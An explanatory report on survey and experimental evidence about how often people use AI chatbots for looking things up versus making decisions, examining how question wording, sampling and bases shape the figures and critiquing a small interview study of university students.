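# How the Public Uses AI Chatbots for Information and for Decisions

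## What counts as consulting AI for a decision

Chatbots are computer programs that answer in conversation. The best known, such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, run on generative AI, software that composes new text using patterns learned from enormous amounts of existing text. People ask them anything from the boiling point of ethanol to whether to leave a husband. Pollsters, universities and the companies that run the chatbots have studied what the public uses them for. In much of that research, people mostly look things up, and fewer say they turn to a chatbot when they have a choice to make. The size of that gap, and whether it is fair to say that people "rarely" consult chatbots for decisions, depend a good deal on what a researcher counts as a decision and whom the researcher asks.

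Many people also see AI answers without opening a chatbot. Search engines such as Google and Bing now place an AI search summary, a short AI-written answer, above the ordinary results. Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan American polling organisation, asks about these summaries separately from chatbots, and its *Americans have mixed feelings about AI summaries in search results* also treats them as separate from traditional search results. Summaries have become harder to distinguish from chatbots because users can now type a follow-up question under a summary and continue in conversation, an option Google announced in *Just ask anything* (January 2026). According to PPC Land's *Google Search gets agents, a new search box and Gemini 3.5* (2026), the option went live worldwide on desktop and mobile on 19 May 2026. Somebody who uses it is talking to a chatbot, but may well say no when Pew asks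 about "an artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot like ChatGPT, Gemini or Copilot".

Information retrieval means asking for facts, explanations or summaries, whether or not the user has a decision to make. *The Impact of AI Generated Content on Decision Making* (Li, Chen and Demartini, 2026) uses the term for reading up on news or a controversial topic and for getting a first explanation of an unfamiliar concept. Decision support means asking for help with a particular choice, such as asking a chatbot to compare two phone contracts or recommend one.

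Formal decision support is a narrower category, in which AI advice has a set place in a structured decision with stated options, stated criteria and a person responsible for the result. The term comes from the "decision support systems" of 1970s management research. *Decision Support Systems* (Scott Morton, 1979) described them as a way to support managers, without replacing them, in decisions that neither a manager nor an automated system could make as well alone. A clinic uses formal decision support if it requires nurses to check a program's urgency score against their own judgement before sending a patient home, but a patient who consults a chatbot at home does not, even about a serious matter. Whether or not the support is formal, a decision is consequential if a mistake would do serious harm or be hard to reverse, as is often the case in health, money, work or law.

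### Five steps of use

"Consulting AI" can mean seeing an AI answer, asking for information, asking for advice on a choice, acting on the advice, or letting AI make the choice. A gardener whose knee swells after a weekend of digging could do any of these.

On Monday a woman with a swollen knee searches the web for a cooling gel, and an AI summary above the results lists common causes of swelling. She has seen an AI answer without asking for one. That evening she asks a chatbot for information, describing the knee and typing "is this swelling serious?" On Tuesday the knee is no better, and she asks for advice on a choice: "should I keep Thursday's doctor's appointment or wait a week?" The chatbot recommends waiting, and she acts on the advice by cancelling the appointment. She would be delegating the decision if she gave an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks for its user, access to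 her calendar and insurance account, told it to arrange whatever care the knee needs, and learned what it had picked from a confirmation email.

She could have stopped on Monday evening. If the chatbot had answered "is this swelling serious?" with "probably not", she might have cancelled the appointment. A researcher who sorted her messages by their wording would correctly file that question under information, even though the answer had settled whether she saw a doctor. The chat log wouldn't show the cancellation, because she would have made it after closing the window. Sorting by wording can also lead to the opposite error. If she had asked whether to keep the appointment, disliked the reply and gone anyway, the researcher would count the exchange as decision support even though it hadn't changed what she did.

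Management theorists encountered this overlap half a century ago. *A Framework for Management Information Systems* (Gorry and Morton, 1971) built on the economist Herbert Simon's division of problem solving into three phases. In the "intelligence" phase, a person searches for conditions that call for a decision. In "design", they work out possible courses of action, and in "choice", they select one. By this scheme, the gardener's question about the swelling belongs to intelligence, because she is finding out whether she has a decision to make. Looking things up is then the first part of deciding. Scott Morton drew a similar lesson from chess. A computer that supports a player would retrieve grandmasters' moves in the opening, point out problems with a move the player has in mind or suggest a few moves in the middle game, and calculate the best move near the end. He counted all of this as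 decision support, including the retrieval.

So broad a definition excludes very little, since almost any fact may bear on some later choice. (Gorry and Morton did exclude some things, such as payroll runs and simple status reports, as information handling that involves no decision.) Sorting questions by what the person asks for is cruder, but a pollster or a reader of chat logs can do it. This method doesn't count choices that people settle by asking a plain factual question, and a low figure for decision support may partly reflect that.

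Whether an answer had any effect is a matter of reliance, which means letting AI output change what one believes or does, whether or not one says one trusts it. Experimenters can observe reliance directly. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) the researchers counted how often participants accepted AI-generated answers, and asked them in a separate question how much they trusted the AI. Where the answers are numbers, experimenters often use the weight of advice, the share of the distance from a person's first estimate to the advice that the person moves after seeing it:

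weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

If the gardener expects to be out of the garden for two weeks, reads "six weeks" in the chatbot's reply and then settles on three, her weight of advice is (3 − 2) ÷ (6 − 2), or 0.25. A person who ignores the advice scores 0, and one who adopts it fully scores 1.

### How survey design moves the figures

Much of the evidence on how many people are like the gardener comes from surveys. Two careful surveys can produce very different percentages for what looks like the same behaviour, often because they use different bases (the groups from which the percentages are calculated).

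Pew's health survey of June 2026 found that 15% of all U.S. adults use chatbots to help decide whether to see a doctor, and that 34% use them for at least one of eight listed health reasons (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026, *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*). Deciding whether to see a doctor is one of the eight, so everyone in the 15% is also in the 34%, and we can divide the first figure by the second (15 ÷ 34 = 0.44). Among people who use chatbots for health, then, about 44% do so to help decide whether to see a doctor. Because Pew rounds its percentages, the true ratio could be anything from 42% (14.5 ÷ 34.5) to 46% (15.5 ÷ 33.5), before any sampling error.

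The detailed results from Pew Research Center (2026) show that Pew asked the question only of chatbot users, who make up 51% of adults, and that 29% of them said yes. Multiplying the two gives the same 15% of all adults (0.51 × 0.29 = 0.148).

| Base | Respondents in that group | Share using chatbots to help decide whether to see a doctor |
|---|---|---|
| All U.S. adults | 3,488 | 15% |
| Chatbot users | 1,919 | 29% |
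| People who use chatbots for any of the eight health reasons | 1,306 | about 44% |

All three rows describe the same people, but a headline writer can make the practice look marginal by citing the first or common by citing the last. Percentages from chat logs have a different kind of base, because they are shares of messages rather than people. If the gardener sends 199 messages about recipes and one about her knee, only half a percent of her messages concern a health decision, even though she has consulted AI about one.

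The answer also depends on the time window a question covers. Suppose the gardener asked about her knee in March and a pollster reaches her in June. She should say yes to a question about "ever" or "the past year" and no to one about "the past 30 days". Questions that use "ever" can also differ. In 2024 Pew asked people whether they had "ever used" a chatbot. By February 2026 Pew Research Center (2026) was asking "do you ever use" one, which should exclude people who tried ChatGPT once and gave it up. Some surveys use more than one window. HealthDay's *One in four use AI for health information* (2026) describes a West Health-Gallup Center poll of more than 5,500 adults. Some of the poll's figures cover only people who had used AI for health information in the past 30 days, and readers could easily mistake them for shares of all adults.

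Surveys that ask about a short period probably undercount the use of chatbots for decisions more than their use for information. A survey of the past 30 days will count someone who looks things up every day, but someone who consults a chatbot about one big choice a year has only about an 8% chance (30 ÷ 365) of having done so in that period. People seldom change jobs or consider an operation, so the survey would find few who had recently consulted a chatbot about such a decision, even if everyone who faced one did so.

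The form of the question can also affect the figures. Some pollsters show a list of uses and ask people to select all that apply, while others ask for a yes or no on each use. Pew Research Center's *When Online Survey Respondents Only 'Select Some That Apply'* describes a 2018 experiment that randomly assigned 4,581 adults to one format or the other and asked about unpleasant experiences, such as losing a job and struggling to find another. The yes/no format gave higher figures for all twelve items, by 8 percentage points on average and by as much as 16. Pew chose unpleasant experiences because people have little reason to invent them, so the higher figures are more likely to be accurate. People given a list probably tick a few items and move on. However, *Comparison of Select-All-That-Apply Items with Yes/No Forced Choice Items* reports no difference when both formats appeared as grids,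 though separate yes/no questions did draw more selections than a select-all grid.

The order of the items hardly changed between formats in Pew's experiment, so a finding that more people use chatbots to search for information than to get advice should hold across formats, even if the percentages change. Responses to vague items may be less stable. In an earlier Pew test, 78% of people said that "honor and duty are my core values" described them well when they had to answer yes or no, compared with 44% when they picked from a list. "Help with decisions" is vaguer than "understand lab results", so its percentage may vary more between formats.

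Answers also depend on how the items are worded. Pew's June survey has one item on figuring out what is causing symptoms and another on deciding whether to go to a doctor. The gardener who asked only whether her swelling was serious, and then stayed at home, might say yes to the first and no to the second.

Survey results also depend on who answers. In a probability sample, the pollster draws people at random from a list that covers the population. Pew recruits by mailing letters to random addresses from a Postal Service file that covers an estimated 90% to 98% of the population. An opt-in sample consists of people who volunteered for surveys, and the pollster adjusts their answers afterwards so that the group resembles the population in age, education and other traits. This adjustment does not reliably correct for whatever made them volunteer. That is a concern for questions about chatbots,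 because people who sign up for online surveys are likely to be comfortable online.

Random sampling also has a weakness, because most people who are selected decline. In Pew's June survey, 86% of the panel members invited took part, but the response rate was 3% after counting everyone who refused or dropped out at earlier stages. Pew therefore weights its answers too, using factors that include how often people use the internet.

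A probability sample lets researchers estimate the error that comes from chance in who is selected. The margin of error for Pew's full June sample is 1.8 percentage points at the 95% confidence level. This means that if Pew drew many such samples, about 95 in 100 would give a result within 1.8 points of the figure for all adults. The share who use chatbots to help decide about a doctor, reported as 15%, could therefore be 13% or 17%. Smaller groups have wider margins. The margin is 3.1 points for the 1,256 respondents aged 30 to 49 and should be about the same for the 1,306 people who use chatbots for health, so a difference of two or three points between two groups of this size could easily be due to chance. Halving a margin takes roughly four times as many respondents. Adding respondents does not fix a badly worded question, and Kikuchi and colleagues warn that wording can also introduce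 error.

Last, a pollster can ask what people do or how they feel about doing it. "Do you ever use" a chatbot to help decide whether to see a doctor asks about behaviour, though the answer depends on memory and candour. "How comfortable would you be" sharing personal health information with one, which Pew asked only of people who already use chatbots for health, is about a situation that some of them may never have been in. Answers to the two kinds of question can differ. A man may feel comfortable with the idea but never have had occasion to try it. In the week she cancelled her appointment, the gardener may tell a pollster that she would not take medical advice from a machine. Li and colleagues found something like the gardener's case in their interviews, a "noticeable discrepancy" between what students thought of AI-generated material and what they did with it.

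## An interview study in which two of 21 students would ask AI for decision support

In the same interviews, 17 of the 21 students (80.95%) used generative AI mainly to look up information, while only two (9.52%) said they would ask AI when they wanted information to support a decision. Li and colleagues published the study in *Human Behavior and Emerging Technologies* in 2026.

### Eight disputes, five texts on each

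The researchers, at the University of Queensland in Australia, recruited 30 students, from undergraduates to PhD candidates, and offered each $30. They recruited half from chemical or environmental engineering because they also wanted to know how knowledge of a subject changes the way people use information about it. All the students worked through the same eight topics in random order. Four involved chemistry: bio-disposable plastic, carcinogenic chemicals, chemical leaks in Ohio, and PFAS, a family of long-lasting industrial chemicals. The other four were legalising LSD, banning TikTok, AI-generated art and drug injection sites.

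On each topic, students read a short description, answered a yes/no question such as whether to ban certain uses of AI-generated content, and rated their confidence in the answer. They then read five texts with arguments and evidence on the question. AI had written some of the texts and the researchers had collected the rest from news media and other websites, but the students didn't yet know which were which. They said whether they had changed their minds, then saw the texts again with sources attached and said whether they had changed their minds this time.

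Li and colleagues swapped the source labels on four of the eight topics (plastic, carcinogens, LSD and TikTok), attributing every AI text to a human source and every human text to AI. Experimenters swap labels to separate the effect of a text from the effect of what readers believe about its author. If readers rate a text lower whenever it has an AI label, whoever wrote it, the label must be responsible. But the swapped topics were the same for every student, so a difference between true and false labels could be a difference between topics. For example, students may hold firmer views on LSD than on AI art. Choosing the swapped topics at random for each student would have avoided this problem.

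In this experiment, a "decision" meant taking a side on a public question. Students faced no consequences for choosing badly, and none of the eight questions involved a choice about their own health, money or work.

### Where 80.95% and 9.52% come from

Li and colleagues describe interviewing every participant, but they coded 22 interviews. Most of their interview percentages correspond to whole numbers of students out of 22. For example, 4.55% is one student, 13.63% is three and 54.55% is twelve. The two figures on use instead match 17 and 2 students out of 21, probably because they exclude the one student who never used generative AI or had little intention of using it.

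With groups this small, one person moves a percentage a long way. A third student willing to ask AI for decision support would have raised 9.52% to 14.29%. An exact confidence interval gives a better idea of what two out of 21 can tell us. Its upper limit is the population share p at which a sample of 21 would contain two or fewer such people only 2.5% of the time:

(1 − p)²¹ + 21p(1 − p)²⁰ + 210p²(1 − p)¹⁹ = 0.025

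The solution is about 30%. A similar equation, for the chance of finding two or more, gives a lower limit of about 1%.

| What students said | Students | Share | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| They use AI mainly for information retrieval | 17 of 21 | 80.95% | 58% to 95% |
| They would ask AI for decision support | 2 of 21 | 9.52% | 1% to 30% |
| AI text is as useful as human text for deciding | 12 of 22 | 54.55% | 32% to 76% |
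| They dislike the use of AI text in decisions | 3 of 22 | 13.63% | 3% to 35% |

These intervals account only for the chance variation in a random sample. The students were volunteers, and half came from one branch of engineering, so the true uncertainty is larger for students in general and even larger for the wider public.

Even so, the first two intervals are far apart, and chance in who took part is unlikely to explain the whole gap. More likely, the two figures measure different things, main use and willingness to ask for decision support. A person has only one main use but may be willing to use AI for other things too, so all 17 students who mainly looked things up could also have been willing to ask for advice on a choice.

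The 9.52% may also be only the share of students who brought up decision support themselves, which would be lower than the share who would have agreed if asked. The interviews were semi-structured, meaning that the researchers had a set of open questions and let the conversation move on from there. The sample questions they give cover the students' education, their prior knowledge, the unmasking of the AI texts and the time spent on each topic, but not whether the student would consult AI about a decision. *Optimizing qualitative methods in implementation research* warns that counts from qualitative interviews can mislead, and that counting requires more structured data collection.

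The categories overlap too. In the interview study, a student who asks ChatGPT for the arguments about banning TikTok is retrieving information, because that category includes controversial topics, but in the experiment the same arguments count as "decision-supporting information".

### Finding AI useful while disliking it

None of the students noticed any sign of AI in what they read. Li and colleagues had adjusted their prompts until the AI texts resembled the human ones in style, so the result may not apply to ordinary chatbot output.

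Three students said they disliked the use of AI text in decisions, but all three acknowledged that it had helped them make theirs. They said they were less suspicious of a text with a respectable human source and had found no obvious mistakes in the AI texts. All three thought they might have decided differently if they had known the real sources. The swapped labels worked as the researchers intended, since these students relied on AI while believing they were relying on people.

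Students gave four kinds of reasons for their distrust. Some mistrusted generative AI products in general, and some had bad experiences in which a chatbot gave wrong information or ignored instructions. Students also said that they did not understand how the systems produce their answers and that checking those answers takes extra work. This extra work could help explain the gap between using AI for information and using it for decisions, because leaving an answer unchecked matters more to someone about to act on it than to someone who is merely curious. The interviews don't show whether the students reasoned this way.

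Twelve students considered AI text as useful as human writing for making a decision. They had often used AI without trouble, thought it could outperform human writers, or trusted themselves to judge a text on its content whatever its source. Two students said they would ask AI for decision support, and only one ruled it out for decisions altogether. At least 18 of the 21 neither volunteered to consult AI nor refused to, so "rarely consult" describes them poorly.

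### Labels in larger experiments

Larger studies have found that whether an AI label puts readers off depends on what the readers have to do. Zhu, Weissburg and colleagues (2024), in *Human Bias in the Face of AI*, showed online workers pairs of texts, one by a person and one by AI, and asked which was better. Without labels, the workers could identify the human author at a rate close to chance. In the persuasive-writing task, their preferences followed the labels. They chose the human text 48.9% of the time without labels, 63.7% with correct labels and 31.6% when the researchers swapped the labels.

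When readers compare two similar texts side by side, though, they have little besides the labels to judge by. People respond differently when they read a single text and then give their opinion on its subject. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written argument for a policy and attributed it to an AI, to a human expert or to nobody. Support for the policy rose by an average of 9.74 points out of 100. It rose 1.04 points less under the AI label than under the human one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Among readers who believed the label they saw, the difference was 1.82 points, just short of statistical significance.

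Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025) studied a probability sample of 3,861 British adults in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*. Readers of an article on universal basic income rated it 0.163 points less accurate, on a five-point scale, if a line at the end attributed it to ChatGPT, but their support for the policy did not change significantly. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), labels also made no measurable difference to how much a chatbot persuaded people. Talking to it raised support for a policy by 12.6 points without an AI label and by 13.1 points with one, and 97.8% of those who saw the label remembered it afterwards.

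The evidence on personal advice comes from ratings. *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (Festor, Snels and Kleinberg, 2026) varied the true author and the stated author independently, which Li and colleagues did not do within a topic. In the first experiment, 641 people rated relationship advice, and AI-written advice scored 4.02 out of 5 for overall quality, against 3.58 for advice written by people. The stated author had no significant effect at the threshold the researchers had set. However, the researchers had picked AI texts that earlier readers had judged especially human.

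These experiments make the three reluctant students seem less unusual. An AI label can lower people's opinion of a text, sometimes by a lot, but barely reduce its influence on their views. So a person's stated distrust of AI is weak evidence that they don't rely on it.

### Prior opinion and subject knowledge

The source of a text was only one of the things the students weighed. Nineteen of the 22 were less likely to change their minds about an issue they had already heard of and formed a view on. They said they would do so only if the new information was convincing enough, they came to accept that they had been wrong, or other people pressured them. In the experiment, too, students were less likely to change sides the more familiar they said a topic was (a coefficient of −0.489 in the researchers' statistical model), and more likely to do so the more helpful they found the texts (0.847).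 Each coefficient is a change in the logarithm of the odds, so if familiarity entered the model on its original five-point scale, each extra point multiplied the odds of a change by about 0.61.

Subject knowledge affected how students read. Of the chemistry and environmental engineering students, 90.9% (consistent with ten of eleven) linked the chemical topics to their courses or research, and they said their training let them quickly check facts themselves. PhD students in those fields paid more attention to the chemistry than to an author's conclusions. Students without this background either spent longer on the texts or decided without fully understanding them. They tended to adopt a conclusion from the material or keep their first opinion.

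Li and colleagues also conclude that people change their minds less on topics that require expertise. The interviews support this better than their model does, because topic type is not among the eight significant predictors in their table.

### Errors in the paper

That table has other problems. Li and colleagues write of ten significant predictors of a changed opinion, two more than they list. They also write that students were less likely to change their minds on topics with swapped labels, with a coefficient of −0.807, but the table gives "patternTrue" a coefficient of +0.807. These results agree if "True" marks topics with true sources, but contradict each other if it marks topics with swapped sources, as a figure caption suggests. Li and colleagues never define the term. Depending on its meaning, swapped labels multiplied the odds of a change by either 0.45 or 2.24, so the study can't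 support a claim about the direction of the effect.

They also report that 87.27% of participants changed an opinion at least once. In a group of 30, the nearest possible figures are 86.67% (26 people) and 90% (27 people). The smallest group that could give 87.27% is 55 people, with 48 changing an opinion.

Li and colleagues also contradict themselves about whether they checked the quality of the AI texts, which affects the finding that AI text was as useful as human text. According to the methods section, five reviewers scored the texts for accuracy and sufficiency, and only those averaging above 4 out of 5 entered the experiment. In the limitations section, Li and colleagues say they had no systematic quality control for the AI texts. If the first account is right, the students judged AI writing that experts had already screened, which is better than what a student gets by typing a question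 into ChatGPT.

### From 21 students to several thousand

None of these errors affects the interview counts, and small interview studies can be useful. *Open-ended interview questions and saturation* cites research in which 12 to 16 interviews were enough to identify the main themes, and explains that small samples find only the most common ones. If a share p of students hold some view and would mention it, the chance that at least one of 22 does so is 1 − (1 − p)²². That is 90% for a view held by one student in ten and 49% for a view held by three in a hundred. The Queensland interviews can therefore establish that some students use AI readily for information and hesitate over decisions, and can suggest why, but they can't show how many students do this.

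Not all larger student surveys cover decision support. *Student Generative AI Survey 2026* (Stephenson and Armstrong, 2026) reports that 95% of 1,054 British undergraduates used AI in some way, and that 61% had used it to explain concepts when preparing assessed work. Its lists of uses have no item on decisions, and the closest item is "friendship, company, advice or tackling loneliness", at 15%.

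In a survey by UCAS, the British university admissions service, 57% of the 3,836 students who use AI considered it trustworthy for helpful information, and 10% trusted it and used it "to make important decisions". The 10% is close to the interview study's 9.52% partly by chance, since using AI to make an important decision is a stronger commitment than asking it for supporting information. In the UCAS survey, 48% of AI users had used AI to explore courses, university life or where to study. At least 38% of AI users had therefore consulted AI about their higher education without saying that they trust it and use it for important decisions.

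## What national surveys say people use chatbots for

Students are a poor guide to the general public because nearly all of them use AI, while 49% of the 5,119 American adults Pew Research Center surveyed in February 2026 said they ever used a chatbot. Pew's June health survey found 51%, a difference small enough that it could easily be due to chance. In the February survey, Pew then asked the users what they do with chatbots.

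### Nine uses, none of them a decision

Users answered yes or no to each of nine uses.

| Use | Share of chatbot users | Share of all adults |
|---|---|---|
| Searching for information | 86% | 42% |
| Tasks at work (people in paid work only) | 63% | 38% |
| Fun or entertainment | 51% | 25% |
| Creating or editing images or videos | 48% | 24% |
| Medical advice | 42% | 20% |
| Diet and fitness information | 40% | 20% |
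| News | 27% | 13% |
| Emotional support or advice | 20% | 10% |
| Companionship | 8% | 4% |

Searching for information is by far the most common use in Pew's survey, but none of the nine items mentions making a decision. The two items about advice come closest, but a man who asks a chatbot what his cholesterol result means could say yes to "medical advice" without having a choice to make. Other items may include decisions. A shop manager who asks which of two suppliers to use is doing a task at work, and the gardener's question about her knee would count as searching for information. So we can't tell from Pew's survey how many Americans consult chatbots about decisions, and the high figure for information isn't evidence that few do.

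The survey found that 49% of adults use chatbots, so no more than 49% can consult them about decisions. Between 20% and 30% of adults use chatbots for medical advice or for emotional support or advice, depending on how much the two groups overlap. Only some of these people had a decision to make. In June, Pew asked about a particular decision, whether to see a doctor, and 15% of adults said they use chatbots to help with it. Asking about ten such decisions would presumably identify more people than asking about any one of them.

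Pew also asked users whether chatbots help or hurt them in five respects. About 58% said chatbots help them be better informed, and about 61% said chatbots help their productivity. Only 13% thought chatbots help their relationships with other people, and 15% thought chatbots hurt those relationships. Pew didn't ask whether chatbots lead people to make better or worse choices.

In August 2024, 33% of adults said they had ever used a chatbot. By February 2026, the share had risen to 49%. The true growth is probably larger, because the 2026 question was worded more strictly. In the 2026 survey, 24% of adults used a chatbot at least daily, 10% several times a week and 15% less often.

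Older people are much less likely to use chatbots, but those who do are about as likely as users overall to search for information with them. In *Americans and AI 2026*, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) report that 66% of adults under 30 use chatbots, compared with 42% of those aged 50 to 64 and 23% of those aged 65 or over. In the two older groups, 37% and 20% of all adults use them to search for information. Dividing these figures by the share of each group that uses chatbots gives 88% and 87% of users, compared with 86% for users of all ages.

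About one in five adults under 30 uses chatbots for emotional support or advice, or roughly 30% of chatbot users in that age group. Among adults aged 30 to 49, about one in ten does, or 16% of users. These figures are rough, but young users seem more willing to bring personal matters to a chatbot.

### Advice that counts as information

Surveys in other countries have also asked about using AI for advice, and some have counted advice as information. Simon, Nielsen and Fletcher (2025) surveyed about 2,000 people in each of six countries (Argentina, Denmark, France, Japan, the UK and the US) for *Generative AI and News Report 2025*, published by the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism at Oxford. They asked what people had tried to use generative AI for in the past week. The share who had used it to get information rose from 11% in 2024 to 24% in 2025, overtaking the share who had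 used it to create text, images and other media, which rose from 14% to 21%.

In this survey, "getting information" includes asking for advice (11%) and getting recommendations (8%), both of which would often be decision support. Researching a topic was the most common use in this category, at 15%. Asking for advice and getting answers to factual questions were tied at 11%, both up from 6% the year before. Of the 24% of people who got information from AI in a given week, nearly half had asked it for advice (11 ÷ 24 = 0.46), so the 24% figure covers more than looking things up.

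Part of the rise from 11% to 24% may come from the questionnaire, which added "researching a topic" as an option in 2025. Most of the rise probably reflects wider use of generative AI, as the share who had used any in the past week rose from 18% to 34%. The option for advice was the same in both years, so the new option is less likely to have affected the advice figures.

Weekly use in 2025 ranged from 26% in Japan and 28% in the UK to 51% in Argentina. YouGov ran the survey using opt-in samples with quotas for age, gender, region and political leaning. Such samples tend to overrepresent educated people. Simon and colleagues advise readers to ignore differences of two percentage points or less.

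The British consumer organisation Which? surveyed more than 4,000 consumers and found that 51% of UK adults use AI search tools in their personal lives, including to look for products and services. People who search for a product often mean to buy one, so many of these product searches were probably the first step in a decision.

In Italy, nearly as many chatbot users seek help with "problem solving" each week as look for information. Savoldi, Attanasio and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI Practices, Literacy, and Divides*, surveyed 1,906 Italian-speaking adults between May and August 2025, of whom 1,533 used chatbots. Among those users, 52% retrieved information at least weekly and 46% used chatbots weekly for problem solving, which the questionnaire defined as support in managing tasks or decisions. One of its three examples was fixing a slow computer, so the 46% probably includes many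 people who wanted to fix a fault rather than make a decision. On a separate list of 24 activities, 23.9% of users picked medical advice and 23.1% personal advice.

These figures don't represent Italy as a whole, because the researchers recruited volunteers through newspapers, social media and messaging apps, and 69% of the respondents were graduates, compared with about 15% of the population. They do show how respondents answer when a questionnaire includes a category with the word "decisions" in it.

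| Survey | Who the percentages describe | Information | Closest items to decision support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, February 2026 | All U.S. adults, ever | 42% | Medical advice 20%, emotional support or advice 10% |
| Simon and colleagues, June–July 2025 | Adults in six countries, past week | 24%, including advice | Asking advice 11%, recommendations 8% |
| Savoldi and colleagues, May–August 2025 | Italian-speaking chatbot users, weekly | 52% | "Problem solving" 46% |

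### What other American polls offered as answers

Looking things up is also the top use in most American polls. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 1,397 randomly selected adults by telephone in March. Of these, 51% had used AI tools to research topics they were curious about, up from 37% a year earlier, while 20% had used them for medical advice and 15% for personal advice. Cheddar reported that searching for information also came first among eight uses in a 2025 poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC.

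Verasight's *The Age of AI* (2025), a survey of 1,500 Americans, found that the most common uses were writing help, recommendations and organisation. A recommendation is usually advice on a choice, such as which film to watch or which vacuum cleaner to buy. Many people pick "recommendations" when pollsters list it as an option, but they would probably say they had searched for information if it weren't listed.

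Question wording even affects how many people are counted as users. Ipsos' *Half of Americans report using AI services* (2026) reports that 50% of adults had used an AI service in the past week, based on a March poll with Epoch AI, which researches trends in AI. A few weeks earlier, 49% had told Pew that they ever used a chatbot. Both polls drew their respondents at random, and the past-week figure would normally be lower, because it leaves out people who used a chatbot less recently. It was probably higher because Ipsos showed people a list of named services, including some built into other products, such as Meta AI and Microsoft Copilot. Someone who had used Copilot inside a spreadsheet might recognise the name but not think of it as a chatbot. Epoch AI's *Polling on AI usage* (2026) explains that people who picked one of these built-in services then had to say how they had reached it,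 as a check on their answer.

### The half who use no chatbot

Most people who don't consult chatbots about decisions don't use them at all. Pew asked the 2,502 non-users in its February survey how much each of five reasons explained why they don't use chatbots.

| Reason for not using chatbots | Major reason | Minor reason |
|---|---|---|
| Not interested in using them | 60% | 23% |
| Concerned about how personal information will be used | 54% | 24% |
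| Don't trust them to give accurate information | 45% | 30% |
| Don't know how to use them | 29% | 26% |
| Think others will judge them | 3% | 11% |

Non-users rated each reason separately, so the table doesn't show which mattered most to any one person. Lack of interest could also result from the other reasons, such as expecting wrong answers. Pew didn't ask about some reasons for not using chatbots to make decisions, such as preferring to ask a person or wanting to work things out alone.

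Only 5% of non-users said they were extremely or very likely to use a chatbot in the next 12 months, and another 16% said somewhat likely. If everyone in both groups started and no current user stopped, the share of adults using chatbots would rise from 49% to about 60% (0.21 × 51 = 10.7 points).

In Italy, Savoldi and colleagues divided the 373 non-users they surveyed into two groups. About 40% didn't know of chatbots or didn't know how to use them, and most of these people (70.2%) said they might start if they had help understanding and using them. The other 60% had chosen not to use chatbots or saw no use for them, and nearly a third of this group had no interest in ever starting. Training would probably persuade few people in this second group.

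Some people who don't use chatbots still read AI answers. In Pew's survey, 60% of adults said they read the AI summaries at the top of search results, but only 49% use chatbots. At least 11% of adults must therefore read AI summaries without using a chatbot, and the figure could be much higher.

### Is the doubt about accuracy justified?

For *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,000 Americans in May 2025 who used a chatbot at least once a month. In the previous 30 days, 81% reported receiving a false or inaccurate answer, although 27% said this happened only rarely. The true rate was probably higher, since users can report only the errors they notice. However, people now use newer models, which may make fewer errors.

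A much smaller share of the Italian users, 39.5%, said they had ever noticed errors or bias in a chatbot's output, and another 24.3% weren't sure. The question format may explain part of the difference, because Warren and colleagues asked how often errors occurred, and four of the five possible answers meant that the person had seen one. Of the 334 Italians who described a problem, 100 wrote about hallucinations, which are false statements that a chatbot presents as fact. Six described errors in high-stakes matters such as law and tax, including references to legal articles that don't exist.

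In the survey by Warren and colleagues, 94.7% of respondents sometimes checked chatbots' answers, 3.9% never did and 1.4% always did. The questionnaire asked about seven ways of checking, from looking for confirmation online to asking an expert, so the 1.4% may include only people who use all seven every time. Respondents most often looked for more information online or read the sources the chatbot supplied. Comparing several chatbots was among the least common methods.

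For health or medical advice, 79% of respondents said it would be important to know that a chatbot lacked confidence in its answer. The figure was 77% for legal matters, 72% for financial planning and decisions, and 59% for everyday needs such as recipes and trips. When asked about checking, 38.9% said high stakes prompted them to double-check an answer. In separate interviews with eight users, one said checking sources was extra work they would probably skip in a rush. The Queensland students had also complained about the extra work.

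Warren and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 5,151 people each looked at a screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about gardening, mathematics or medicine. People trusted the medical answers least, whether or not the chatbot displayed its confidence or its sources. This suggests that people are warier of AI on medical matters, but it doesn't show that they would refuse its advice, because nobody had to act on an answer.

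Many people use AI to look things up even though they are wary of it. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 51% had used AI for research, but only 21% thought they could trust AI-generated information most or almost all of the time. In the six-country survey, half of the people who had recently seen AI answers in search results said they trusted them, and many said they check answers about health or politics against other sources.

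### Why company polls report the reverse

Some companies have published polls in which most respondents say they use AI to make decisions. Clear Spark Digital's press release *Nearly 80% of Americans Make Decisions Based on AI* (2026) reports that 78.5% of 2,127 adults surveyed in April had made a "real-life decision based on information from an AI tool". Another company, which offers several chatbots through one app, announced that 62% of 4,312 adults in the US, the UK, Canada and Australia rely on AI to guide "at least one major life decision each month".

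Clear Spark Digital recruited its respondents through Prolific, a website where people sign up for paid online studies. Only 2.4% of them had never used an AI tool to find information, whereas 27% of respondents in Quinnipiac's telephone poll volunteered that they had never used AI tools for anything. Clear Spark Digital also found that 48% of its respondents used AI tools daily, twice the share of adults who told Pew they use chatbots that often.

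The poll also included few older people. In *I surveyed 2,127 people about AI search* (2026), a post about the poll, Clear Spark Digital says that the oldest group had only 100 members, about 5% of the sample, although people over 60 make up more than a quarter of American adults. They are the age group least likely to use chatbots.

Among the respondents who had used AI to find information, about 80% had based a decision on it (78.5 ÷ 97.6 = 0.80). If the same were true of the 42% of adults in Pew's survey who search for information with chatbots, about 34% of all adults would have done so. Even this estimate is probably too high, because people who use AI every day have more chances to act on what it tells them. But if a third of adults had based a decision on AI, it would be strange to say that people "rarely" do so.

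The rest of the difference comes from the wording. A "real-life decision" can be as small as which restaurant to try, and the question sets no time limit, so anyone who has ever used a chatbot for one such choice can answer yes. So can people who only wanted a fact and then acted on it. The gardener who asked whether her swelling was serious and then cancelled her appointment would say yes to Clear Spark Digital, but Pew would count her under searching for information. The company's question is loose, but it picks up decisions like hers, which lists of uses miss.

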